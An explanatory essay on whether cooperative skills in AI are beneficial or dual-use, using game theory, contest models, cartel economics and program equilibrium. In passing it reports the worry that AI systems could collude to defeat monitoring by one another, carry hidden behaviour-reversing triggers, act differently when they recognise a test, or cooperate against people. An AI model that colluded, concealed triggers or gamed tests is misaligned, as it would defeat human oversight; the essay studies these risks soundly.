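# Are cooperative capabilities in AI beneficial or dual-use?

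## Cooperative skills and the ways they can do harm

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI can help people, organisations and machines reach outcomes that benefit them all. Its researchers study the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding what others want, communicating with them, and making agreements that hold. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out an agenda for the field and warned that these abilities can also do harm.

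One cooperative skill is the ability to commit to a course of action. Suppose two traders who distrust each other each leave a deposit with a lawyer. A trader who breaks the deal loses the deposit to the other, so each can believe the other's promise. But one trader could also arrange with the lawyer, on his own, to lose a deposit if his rival refuses to pay him off and he then fails to ruin her business. The deposit would make his threat believable, just as it did the promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, says that whatever allows an agent to commit to a mutually beneficial agreement could also allow it to commit to a coercive threat.

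Cooperative skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, traces the term to Cold War export controls, where it described items with both civilian and military uses.

### Cooperation problems and payoff tables

A cooperation problem is a situation in which agents could all be better off but cannot easily reach the better outcome. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, write such situations down as payoff tables. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff first, and higher is better. Dafoe and colleagues give the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known cooperation problem, these payoffs:

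| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 0. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. If both cooperated instead, each would get 1. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement because it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

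Talking does not help here because both players already know everything about the game, but being able to make a commitment does. When Row can commit to cooperating if and only if Column cooperates, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so Column cooperates. If Row instead committed to cooperating unconditionally, Column would defect and get 1.5.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight:

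| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. In both of them one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers the one in which the other gives way. If Row visibly locks the steering wheel, Column can choose only between 0.5 and 0, and swerves. Dafoe and colleagues count this as a case in which commitment averts disaster, and so it is, since nobody crashes. But Column ends with 0.5 in a game where both drivers could have had 1, and Row has pocketed the difference. Whether Row prevented a collision or extorted half a point depends on which cell one takes as the starting point. (If both drivers lock their wheels at once, they crash.)

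Like these two games, most situations mix common and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues report that when two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. In games of pure conflict, such as chess, the players have nothing to cooperate about. When interests are mixed, the common interest makes a deal worth having, but the conflicting interest gives each side a reason to mislead or threaten the other over the terms of the deal.

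### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that help with cooperation problems into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means taking adequate account of what others will do, and of the beliefs and preferences behind it. It includes theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. A self-driving car needs something like it to judge whether a pedestrian hurrying along with her eyes on her phone has noticed the car. Understanding can matter even when nobody has a selfish motive. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a certain colleague joins him, and the colleague always prefers problem C. If he knows her preference, both get 1. If he doesn't know it and guesses wrong, he gets 0 and she gets 0.5. A fraudster uses the same ability to work out which of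 his customers are lonely or short of money.

Communication gives agents a more direct route to that kind of knowledge. Two friends can find a free evening faster by comparing calendars than by guessing. Speed matters as well. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow installed their hotline afterwards. When interests diverge, agents have trouble getting others to believe them. In the game of Chicken, a driver can announce that he will go straight, but the other driver can pretend not to hear. One remedy is a costly signal, an action that is too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in a gruelling course. But an agent that learns to sound trustworthy when it is telling the truth can use the same skill to deceive, as the seller of a bad used car might.

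A binding commitment can be a promise or a threat. Some commitment devices change an agent's incentives, as a penalty clause does, while others remove options, as when a general burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. A contract takes effect only when all parties sign, but an agent can commit to a threat without the other side's agreement. For example, a customer might tell a café owner, in front of the customer's many followers, that he will post a ruinous review unless the owner waives his bill. He has then staked his reputation on carrying out the threat.

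Institutions are rules, norms and shared expectations, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. They can change the game people are playing, for instance by making it repeat. If two players expect to keep meeting in the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and care enough about later rounds, a strategy such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can sustain cooperation, because a player who defects now can expect the other to defect in the next round. Online ratings create the same incentive among strangers, since an eBay seller with a good score could lose it by cheating. Dark web markets also use reputation systems, which help criminals trust one another.

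In the forum post *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff recalls that the description of understanding, communication and commitment sounded dangerous on first reading, because deception, manipulation and extortion require the same skills.

### Three kinds of harm

Cooperation can hurt people who have no part in it. A payoff table lists only the players, so a Pareto improvement for them may still harm others. Suppose the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma are firms, where "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting the other firm. The conditional commitment that let Row and Column cooperate now gives each firm 1 instead of 0, but suppose the high prices cost customers 3. Social welfare, measured here as the sum over everyone affected, including those outside the agreement, then falls from 0 to −1, even though the firms have fully solved their cooperation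 problem.

Exclusion is the general term for harm to those outside a group that cooperates well. Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms others or defeats competition that society wants, as when firms fix prices, bidders rig an auction or students share answers in an exam. The foundation's course acknowledges that no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. The example of the two firms supports this, because the two players' payoffs don't distinguish a cartel from a peace treaty. Telling them apart requires looking at who else is affected and what purpose the competition served.

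Allan Dafoe, lead author of the 2020 paper, discussed exclusion in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised factory farming, where humans have become better at cooperating with one another at the expense of animals that cannot bargain. Dafoe took this as a possible warning that people could be left behind as trading partners and decision makers if AI systems come to cooperate far better with each other than with people. He also named collusion between AI systems as probably one of the biggest downsides of the research programme, because some safety methods rely on one system to watch another.

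A different harm comes from what agents pick up along the way. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as getting something from another through threats or force, and they argue that an agent may gain coercive skill as a by-product of learning to cooperate. The worry is sharpest for communication where interests partly conflict. To cooperate there, an agent has to send messages that others take as honest and to spot the dishonest ones, and both abilities are useful to an agent with worse aims. They hold that coercion is worse than exclusive cooperation in one respect: cooperation at least benefits those who take part, while coercion does not guarantee even that. (They list deception among coercive capabilities, which stretches their own definition, since a lie is neither a threat nor force. It belongs with the harms in any case.)

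Cooperation itself often depends on punishment and rivalry. Tit-for-tat works because it retaliates, and a legal contract works because the parties accept in advance that a court may penalise them for a breach. *Back-fire Risks* makes the same point about social norms, which fail if nobody can punish violators. Coercive power is not always harmful. Most people want parents to be able to hold a child back from a busy road, and want the state to have more force than any gang. Competition also helps groups learn, because rivals challenge each other more as they improve. Dafoe and colleagues think contests between groups plausibly drove the major transitions in biological and cultural evolution. If such contests are also a good way to train AI agents, they will tend to teach the agents to fight as well as to cooperate.

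Where cooperation depends on the threat of punishment, removing the dangerous ability may also remove the useful one. This problem differs from exclusion and coercion, which are harms that one might hope to subtract from the benefits.

### Skill and disposition

None of this depends on whether an agent is kind. In the interview, Dafoe was concerned with skill at solving cooperation problems, which is something a system is able to do, rather than a disposition to be nice, which is something it tends to do. In ordinary speech, a cooperative person is generous and easy to deal with.

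A house sale shows the difference between a pleasant assistant and a skilled one. Suppose the seller would accept 280,000 and the buyer would pay up to 300,000, so a deal creates a gain of 20,000 to divide. A pleasant assistant acting for the buyer might mention the 300,000 in its first message and lose its client the whole gain. A skilled and loyal delegate keeps the limit private, establishes that a deal is possible, and settles somewhere in between. It is not generous, but it avoids the outcome in which both sides bluff, talks collapse and everyone loses the 20,000. Dafoe says he would want his own AI system to be this kind of faithful delegate in a negotiation, and he expects others will too.

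Chatbots' politeness is weak evidence about their cooperative skill. Dafoe observed that they had mostly dealt with individual users and had seldom faced cooperation problems. In its unit on *Mixed Motive Settings*, the Cooperative AI Foundation described the language models of its time as very accommodating and not very strategic, and expected this to change. Dispositions are no easier to sort into good and bad than skills. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which supports cooperation in some settings and contributes to conflict in others.

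When an agent makes no threats in a test, it is hard to tell whether it is unable to make a convincing one or able but disinclined, and it may behave differently once it recognises that it is being tested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises this problem with test scenarios and proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into the separate capabilities and propensities that produce it.

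### What the dispute is about

The term "cooperative capabilities" is used in two senses. In its mission statement, the foundation reserves it for capabilities that raise social welfare across a wide range of environments, and contrasts these with dual-use ones. In that sense, cooperative capabilities are beneficial by definition. Dafoe and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any ability that helps agents solve cooperation problems, whatever else it can be used for. In its call for research proposals, the foundation refers to this broader set as "cooperation-relevant capabilities". From here on, "cooperative capability" and "cooperative skill" have the broad sense, which leaves open whether they do good.

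The first dispute is whether, if many agents become more skilled at cooperating, the gains outweigh the exclusion, collusion and coercion that come with that skill. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that they do, provided the increase in skill is large and widely shared. The second dispute is whether anyone can advance the beneficial skills separately. That would be differential progress, which means advancing risk-reducing capabilities faster than risk-increasing ones. The standard example is putting seat belts in cars before the cars get fast. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid the dangerously dual-use ones.

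Someone who thinks cooperative skills clearly do more good than harm can treat the ability to develop the beneficial ones without the harmful ones as a bonus. For someone who doubts the net benefit, the case for working on these skills rests almost entirely on that ability, and if the skills can't be separated, it may be sensible to leave some of them alone.

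## The argument that widespread cooperative skill does more good than harm

Dafoe and colleagues propose the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which holds that large and widely distributed increases in cooperative skill "tend to be, on net, broadly welfare improving". This allows for losers and exceptions, so one harmful cartel doesn't refute the hypothesis. It also covers only increases that many agents share, so it doesn't apply if one company's software learns to out-negotiate everyone else's.

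Dafoe and his colleagues give three arguments for the hypothesis that widespread cooperative skill does more good than harm. First, cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, and the researchers expect this benefit to outweigh the harm to outsiders overall. Second, gains in coercive skill should mostly cancel out when everyone makes them. Third, history seems to have favoured large cooperative groups over small predatory ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said the hypothesis is probably true, and that he and his colleagues call it a hypothesis because the claim deserves questioning.

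### Insiders' gains and outsiders' losses

Dafoe and colleagues call the cooperators' own gain the first-order effect of cooperation and treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. But "second-order" here means indirect, and an indirect harm can be larger than the direct benefit. For example, a cartel's customers can lose more than its members gain.

Suppose the demand for a good is P = 1 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity buyers take at that price, and the good costs nothing to make. Two firms that compete on price will undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Buyers then take one unit in total and the firms earn nothing. The buyers' gain is what the good is worth to them minus what they pay, which is the area of the triangle under the demand line, or ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

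Now the firms agree to act as a single seller. Their joint revenue is P × Q, or (1 − Q)Q, which is highest when Q is 0.5 and the price is 0.5. (Whether they can hold that price without one of them cheating depends on how often they meet and how much they value later profits.)

| | Firms compete | Firms collude | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' profit | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Buyers' gain | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
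| Social welfare | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

Of the 0.375 that buyers lose, 0.25 goes to the firms. The other 0.125 is lost to everyone, because the firms hold back units that buyers wanted and that would have cost nothing to make. The same thing happens at any price above cost. At a price p between 0 and 0.5, the firms gain p(1 − p), the buyers lose p − p²/2, and society loses the difference, p²/2. At a price of 0.1 the social loss is only 0.005, so a cartel that raises the price slightly mostly transfers money from buyers to firms. But the firms never gain more than the buyers lose, since all they have done is restrict supply.

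Cooperation between the firms can benefit society overall if it also produces something. Suppose the good costs 0.2 a unit to make when the firms work separately and nothing when they pool their know-how. Competition would set the price at 0.2 and leave buyers with ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. After pooling, the firms charge 0.5, earn 0.25 and leave buyers with 0.125. The buyers lose 0.195 and the firms gain 0.25, for a net gain of 0.055. If pooling saved less than about 0.134 a unit, the buyers would lose more than the firms gained. Economists use the term "rent seeking" for the pure form of the problem, in which people work together to transfer value from society to themselves and produce nothing. Dafoe and colleagues list it among the harms of cooperation.

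Cooperation can also benefit outsiders. Two countries that share data on disease outbreaks help protect countries that share nothing. Dafoe and colleagues use pandemic preparedness to show how large the stakes of cooperation can be, since COVID-19 killed millions of people and caused economic damage estimated in the tens of trillions of dollars. A full test of their argument would add up the good and bad effects on outsiders across many kinds of cooperation. They don't attempt this, and they call it an important open question.

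Spreading cooperative skill widely helps because a wider deal can capture value that a harmful deal among a few wastes, though this doesn't follow from the definition of cooperation. Under the cartel, the firms get 0.25 and the buyers 0.125, out of a possible 0.5. If the buyers were as well organised as the firms, they could pay the firms 0.3 to sell at cost. The firms would then have 0.3, the buyers would keep 0.2, and nothing would be wasted. This is probably the best case for the hypothesis, but the buyers are still worse off than when the firms were competing, since they had the whole 0.5 then.

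The wider deal is also much harder to make. If there are a thousand buyers, each gains only 0.000075 from it and would rather let the other 999 pay. The two firms only have to agree with each other, and each gains 0.125 from the cartel. AI delegates that made it easy to organise a thousand buyers would change this, which is a reason to care whether ordinary people get the skill. But giving everybody the same improvement may well help the two firms first, because their agreement is easier to make.

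Cooperating also differs from having the ability to cooperate. Cooperating benefits the cooperators by definition, but the hypothesis is about the ability, which people may use for something else. For example, two drivers in a game of Chicken who both learn to lock their steering wheels have gained a skill, but they can crash if both use it.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test for AI systems based on a board game of alliances and betrayals, deals with this by measuring cooperative skill through the social welfare that players reach. The game is meant to reward cooperating with all the players more than betraying some of them or colluding against the rest. This measure works well when everyone affected is a player. The buyers in the cartel example are not, and a welfare score that counted only the firms would give the cartel the highest rating.

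### Does coercive skill cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues hope that the coercive skill agents gain along with cooperative skill will largely cancel out, just as two chess players who both train gain little advantage over each other. Cooperative gains, by contrast, should add up. They note that the argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth between agents without destroying any.

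A contest model introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock can be used to check this. Two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth V, such as a disputed inheritance or a government subsidy. A puts in effort x, B puts in effort y, and A wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). The number r measures how decisive effort is. When r is 0, the result is a coin toss, and when r is very large, the side that puts in more effort almost always wins. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021), in *From Monopoly to Competition*, interpret r as how well the judge of a contest can observe the contestants' effort.

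A's expected payoff is the chance of winning times V, minus x. A will add effort until one more unit of it brings in exactly one more unit of expected prize, which gives the condition

V · r · xʳ⁻¹ · yʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)² = 1.

B faces the same problem, so in the symmetric equilibrium x equals y. The condition then shrinks to rV/4x = 1, and each side spends rV/4. This holds for r up to 2. With a prize of 100 the results are:

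| Decisiveness (r) | Each side spends | Each side's expected prize | Each side nets | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The expected prize is 50 in every row, so the cancelling argument is right about shares, but it omits what the two sides spend to win the prize. At r = 2, their combined spending equals the prize's full value. Above r = 2, they randomise their effort, and their combined spending still equals the full value on average.

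So it matters what kind of skill the two sides acquire. If each side's effort becomes twice as effective, the factor of two cancels out of the formula for winning, and neither side spends more than before. Two litigants who both hire better lawyers may be in this position. But if a new skill makes the result follow effort more closely, for instance because lobbyists learn exactly which official to press and how, then r goes up and both sides spend more for the same even chance of winning. If the skill only makes pressure cheaper, each side spends the same money as before and exerts more pressure. When a threatening letter costs half as much, each side sends twice as many, and the people who receive them are worse off.

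Waste doesn't rise in every contest. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), which uses a different formula for how the players respond to one another, spending peaks at an intermediate level of competitive pressure, after which the players start to randomise and their expected effort falls. Effort also isn't always wasted. In the contests that Deng and colleagues study, the organiser wants as much effort as possible, as an employer does when workers compete for a bonus. Two laboratories racing to patent a vaccine may overspend, but the race still produces a vaccine, whereas two sides trading threats produce nothing useful.

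Human players do worse than the theory predicts. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) had individuals or groups compete in a contest and sometimes let group members punish one another. Groups spent substantially more than individuals, and more still when their members could punish each other, although in theory neither difference should have affected spending. Both individuals and groups spent more than the equilibrium amount. Punishment is a common way to get a group to cooperate, so here better cooperation within each side increased spending on the contest between them.

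Equal skill is also a special case. Suppose r is 1, the prize is 100, and one unit of A's effort counts for as much as three of B's. In equilibrium both sides spend 18.75. A wins three times out of four and nets 56.25, while B nets 6.25, a quarter of what B would get in an even match. Total spending still drops from 50 to 37.5, because B has little to gain from fighting harder in such an uneven contest. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models a race with different assumptions about cost, and effort there is also highest when the two contestants are evenly matched. This weakens the argument that distributing skill widely reduces waste. If social welfare is just the sum of payoffs, the uneven contest is better than the even one. The reason to want coercive skill spread evenly is that otherwise the weaker side is left with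 as little as B.

Threats of destruction are different, because the damage they can do doesn't depend on the value of what is being contested. Dafoe and colleagues argue that increases in destructive power will often cancel out too, through deterrence. Since nuclear weapons appeared, they write, the world has not seen more destruction, because leaders who have them have become much less aggressive toward each other.

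Deterrence reduces expected harm only if it reduces the chance of war by a larger factor than it increases the damage a war would do. Suppose two countries with ordinary weapons have a 10% chance of a war that would do 10 units of damage, so the expected damage is 1 unit. With far worse weapons, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the war would do 1,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 5 units. War is 20 times less likely, but the expected damage is five times higher. The chance of war would have to fall below 0.1% for the worse weapons to reduce expected damage.

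We can't tell from the historical record which side of that line the world is on. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still be about 46%. Deterrence has also needed cooperative skill, as the US and Soviet governments recognised when they set up a hotline between them. The restraint that Dafoe and colleagues describe is between countries that have nuclear weapons, and it may offer little reassurance to countries without them.

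They also argue that cooperative skill should spread more easily than skill at making threats, because agents benefit from helping others become better cooperators, whereas nobody wants to teach a rival to make better threats. That seems right among people who expect to work together, but a supermarket does not want to teach its suppliers how to hold a common price. And when the same skill serves both cooperation and threats, teaching someone to cooperate also makes them better at threatening.

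### What evolution and history add

The historical argument starts with what biologists call the major transitions in evolution, in which simple cells gave rise to complex ones, single cells to bodies, individuals to colonies, and primates to human society. Dafoe and colleagues see the same trend in human culture, from tribes to cities, territorial states, larger and more cohesive states, and then globalisation. They conclude that greater cooperative capability will plausibly favour larger-scale, more inclusive and broadly beneficial cooperation.

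The trend towards larger structures is hard to dispute, at least among those that survived, but it doesn't show that their members benefit. A body works by stopping its cells from multiplying freely, but unlike with cells, we have to ask whether such control is good for people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe himself said that health and welfare probably fell for the median human between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, and that farming gave rise to inequality and warfare. Yet farming societies were larger and more complex than the bands they displaced. He explains such trends by competition, in which a group that adopts a useful technology puts pressure on all the others to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Such competition favours members' welfare only when their welfare helps the group win.

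#### Generosity at home and war abroad

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how generosity inside groups and hostility between them could have evolved together. Its simulated foragers are altruistic or not, and either tolerant or "parochial", meaning hostile to other groups. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of a group share. The altruist gets back less than 0.001, so would do better not to contribute. Parochial foragers also do worse than tolerant ones, who gain from peaceful contact with their neighbours. If foragers competed only within their groups, both altruism and parochialism would be rare.

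But every generation each group meets another. The more parochial people there are, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile, and a hostile meeting is more likely to lead to war when one group has many more fighters than the other. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, since others won't risk death for their group. In a war 14% of the fighters die. The side with more fighters tends to win, and the winners kill some of the losers and settle their own offspring on the losers' land.

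The simulated population was usually either warlike or peaceful. When it was warlike, on average two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. When it was peaceful, 4% of people were parochial altruists, 24% of meetings were hostile, and most people were tolerant and contributed nothing to their own group. The population was thus more violent when more people were generous to their own group, and Bowles wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *with love comes war* that "we may have become warlike because of our generous nature". If so, cooperation within a group may grow without becoming more inclusive.

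Choi and Bowles's model is limited evidence against the hypothesis. They say that there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and claim only that a warlike predisposition, if there is one, could have evolved alongside altruism. The altruism they model is also a disposition, whereas the hypothesis concerns skill, and someone who is good at making deals can benefit from peaceful neighbours without being generous. One of their results even counts in favour of the hypothesis, since simulations with larger groups, or with more migration between groups, produced fewer parochial altruists and fewer deaths in war.

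Later work has separated the two traits further. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic reading of the model implausible. In five studies with 1,121 participants, they tested a cultural reading, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations.

In one study, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs could keep money or spend it in a way that helped their own side and hurt the other. Fans who were more altruistic towards their own side spent more, as did more parochial fans. In another study, 425 American supporters of the two main parties could also help their own side without hurting the other. People who were generous to their own side and not hostile to the other tended to choose this option.

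The model's predictions about how conflict changes people were less well supported. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people near a hostile border were more altruistic towards their own group than people from the interior, but no more parochial. In a study of 236 Americans, people were slightly more parochial where they perceived more conflict between two groups, but no more altruistic. So the two traits don't reliably rise together. Whether generosity leads to harm depends partly on whether people have a peaceful way to be generous.

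Human cooperation may have origins other than conflict between groups. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* lists shared child-rearing and the demands of finding food as alternatives. The chimpanzees it studies compete intensely between groups but don't raise their young cooperatively, so shared child-rearing can't explain any cooperation they show. If our ancestors learned to cooperate by caring for each other's children, the skill's origins look much more benign.

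In the 1980s, the psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne developed a less benign account, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. It holds that primates evolved large brains in good part to handle social life, where it helped to be able to deceive and outmanoeuvre others as well as form alliances with them. The hypothesis fits the worry that theory of mind can't be limited to friendly uses. Dafoe and colleagues note that both Machiavelli and Sun Tzu advised readers to understand their adversaries' capabilities and intentions. But even if a skill evolved for manipulation, people may now use it mostly for better purposes.

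#### Contracts, criminals and trade

Human institutions are a better comparison than genes, since people design them. Contract law, a major success of human cooperation, penalises breaches but also limits which promises it enforces. A court will not enforce an agreement to fix prices or to divide the proceeds of a burglary. Societies also ban many other kinds of cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues mention peer reviewers who ask authors for payment and policymakers who take personal payments. They also credit competition with rewarding effort, revealing private information and putting resources where they do most good. So the good record of human cooperation reflects both cooperation and a long list of prohibitions, and it isn't clear how much credit belongs to each.

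The screen is imperfect, because criminals who can't go to court have built substitutes, including the rating systems of dark web markets and the Mafia. Rob Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Mafia sustains intense internal cooperation through social codes and very careful vetting of its members. These criminals are skilled cooperators, but they make up a small part of the economy in most countries. That is roughly what one would expect if the hypothesis were true, though policing is partly responsible.

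In the interview, Dafoe's preferred comparison was trade. When two people start to trade, they may shut out someone who used to do business with one of them, but global trade is beneficial on balance because every partner looks for its best role in the world economy. Suppose a customer values a loaf at 5. Her usual baker makes it for 3 and charges 4, so each of them gains 1. A new baker can make it for 1 and charges 3. If she switches, her gain rises from 1 to 2, the new baker gains 2, and the old baker loses the 1 he used to make. The net gain is 2, which equals the saving in production cost.

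In the cartel, by contrast, no cost fell and the firms gained only because buyers paid more. The comparison with trade therefore supports the hypothesis for cooperation that makes things cheaper or makes new things possible, but not for cooperation that works by keeping others out. Even in the good case, Dafoe claimed only that trade *eventually* benefits virtually everyone, which leaves open how long the old baker would have to wait.

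Trade also works only for those who have something to bargain with. Wiblin raised the argument that global wellbeing has fallen over the industrial era because the suffering in factory farms outweighs all that humans have gained. Even if that estimate is wrong, whether the history of human cooperation counts as a success may depend on whether animals count. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that pigs and cows never received any cooperative skill, so the increase was not widely distributed. But then wide distribution becomes a very demanding condition, because a skill would have to reach everybody it affects. No skill reaches animals, infants or people not yet born, who depend on others being disposed to look after them.

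### What analogy can establish about AI

History is good evidence that cooperative skill can build institutions that leave almost everyone in them better off, and that it can also build criminal organisations like the Mafia. It also suggests looking at whether a deal creates value or only moves it, whether the people outside the deal can organise, and whether anyone has the power to forbid the worst deals. History is much weaker evidence about how often cooperative skill turns out well, because there is no comparison case in which people stayed bad at cooperating, and because successful groups left most of the records.

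AI systems also differ from evolved cooperators in ways that affect each argument for the hypothesis. People and chimpanzees evolved among others that reacted to them. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that most AI research develops agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, and that a very capable system built this way is unlikely to cooperate well. If that is right, general capability won't automatically bring cooperative skill, though the human case might suggest it would.

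Deterrence may transfer especially badly to AI systems, because nuclear deterrence has relied on leaders who very much did not want to lose everything. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe observed that most people have diminishing returns to anything they want, so they would refuse to stake a company on an even chance of doubling its value or losing everything. An AI system might value each extra unit of wealth as much as the last. It would then be indifferent to that bet, and would take it at slightly better odds.

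AI systems could find it harder or easier than people do to trust one another. People can guess at one another's goals because human goals fall in a fairly narrow range, whereas AI goals may vary more. Dafoe and Wiblin discussed the possibility that an AI system could carry a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, and that nobody could find it even by inspecting the system's internals. But Dafoe also described a scheme with no human precedent, in which two AI systems build a third that each can verify to be unbiased, then hand their joint decisions to it. If this worked, agents could overcome commitment problems that people have failed to solve throughout history. It would also make collusion between AI systems unusually reliable.

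When asked about the risk that AI systems will cooperate against people, Dafoe gave two reasons for thinking the research worthwhile. The first is that researchers can examine the risks of each part of the field separately, which he put at the top of the agenda. The second is that he considers global coordination so important to a good future that developing more cooperatively skilled AI could bring large benefits. This second argument is strongest for agreements that cover everyone, such as a treaty on pandemics or arms, because few outsiders are left who could be harmed by the members' gains. It is much weaker for skills that a pair of firms could use as easily as a large group of governments.

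## What game theory shows about commitment, understanding and punishment

Arguments about cooperative skill in general are hard to settle because they combine many different effects. Game theorists can study one skill at a time by writing down a game, giving the players a new ability, and working out who gains and who loses. Commitment, understanding, communication and punishment each help in some games and do harm in others, and theorists can often identify the condition that determines which.

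Most of the examples below use the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that researchers usually give it:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets T = 5 (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector.

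### Programs that read each other's code

A player who can commit to cooperating if and only if the other player does will get cooperation, but this commitment is hard to make when both players move at once. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how software can make it. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz took the idea from the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

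The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium between players who choose programs instead of moves. The players can cooperate this way without a court to enforce an agreement and without expecting to play again.

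Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs can enforce any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, even when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the other player can always defect. So programs can also enforce a deal in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates only 40% of the time. Row gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2 and Column gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Column would prefer the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, but if it submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1.

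Which of these deals the players reach depends on what happened before they submitted their programs. If they negotiated as equals, 3 each seems likely. If Row published its program first and refused to change it, Column can do no better than copy it.

Cooperating only with an exact copy of oneself is also fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds that each have 10,000 dollars to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each gets a value of 40,000 if both give to climate change and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to climate change, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. AI managers that read each other's code could solve it, but managers of funds with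 different causes will probably have different code, so a rule that requires an exact copy would fail.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, looked for a sturdier approach. One of his programs cooperates without simulating 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another simulation, but each level has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the top.

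The payoffs of the two designs against different opponents are as follows, with the program's own payoff first:

| Opponent | Exact-copy program | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Itself with one harmless word changed | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| A program that always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| A program that always defects | 1, 1 | 0.99, 1.04 |

The exact-copy program and the simulating program both cooperate perfectly with their own kind. But the exact-copy program takes everything from a harmless stranger, while the simulating program treats the stranger fairly. A test that pairs an agent only with copies of itself would miss this difference, which is the one that matters most to everyone else.

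*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs which work by simulation cannot enforce everything that Tennenholtz's programs can unless they have access to the same random numbers. This may not be much of a loss, since Tennenholtz's programs can enforce outcomes such as the unequal split of 4.2 and 1.2.

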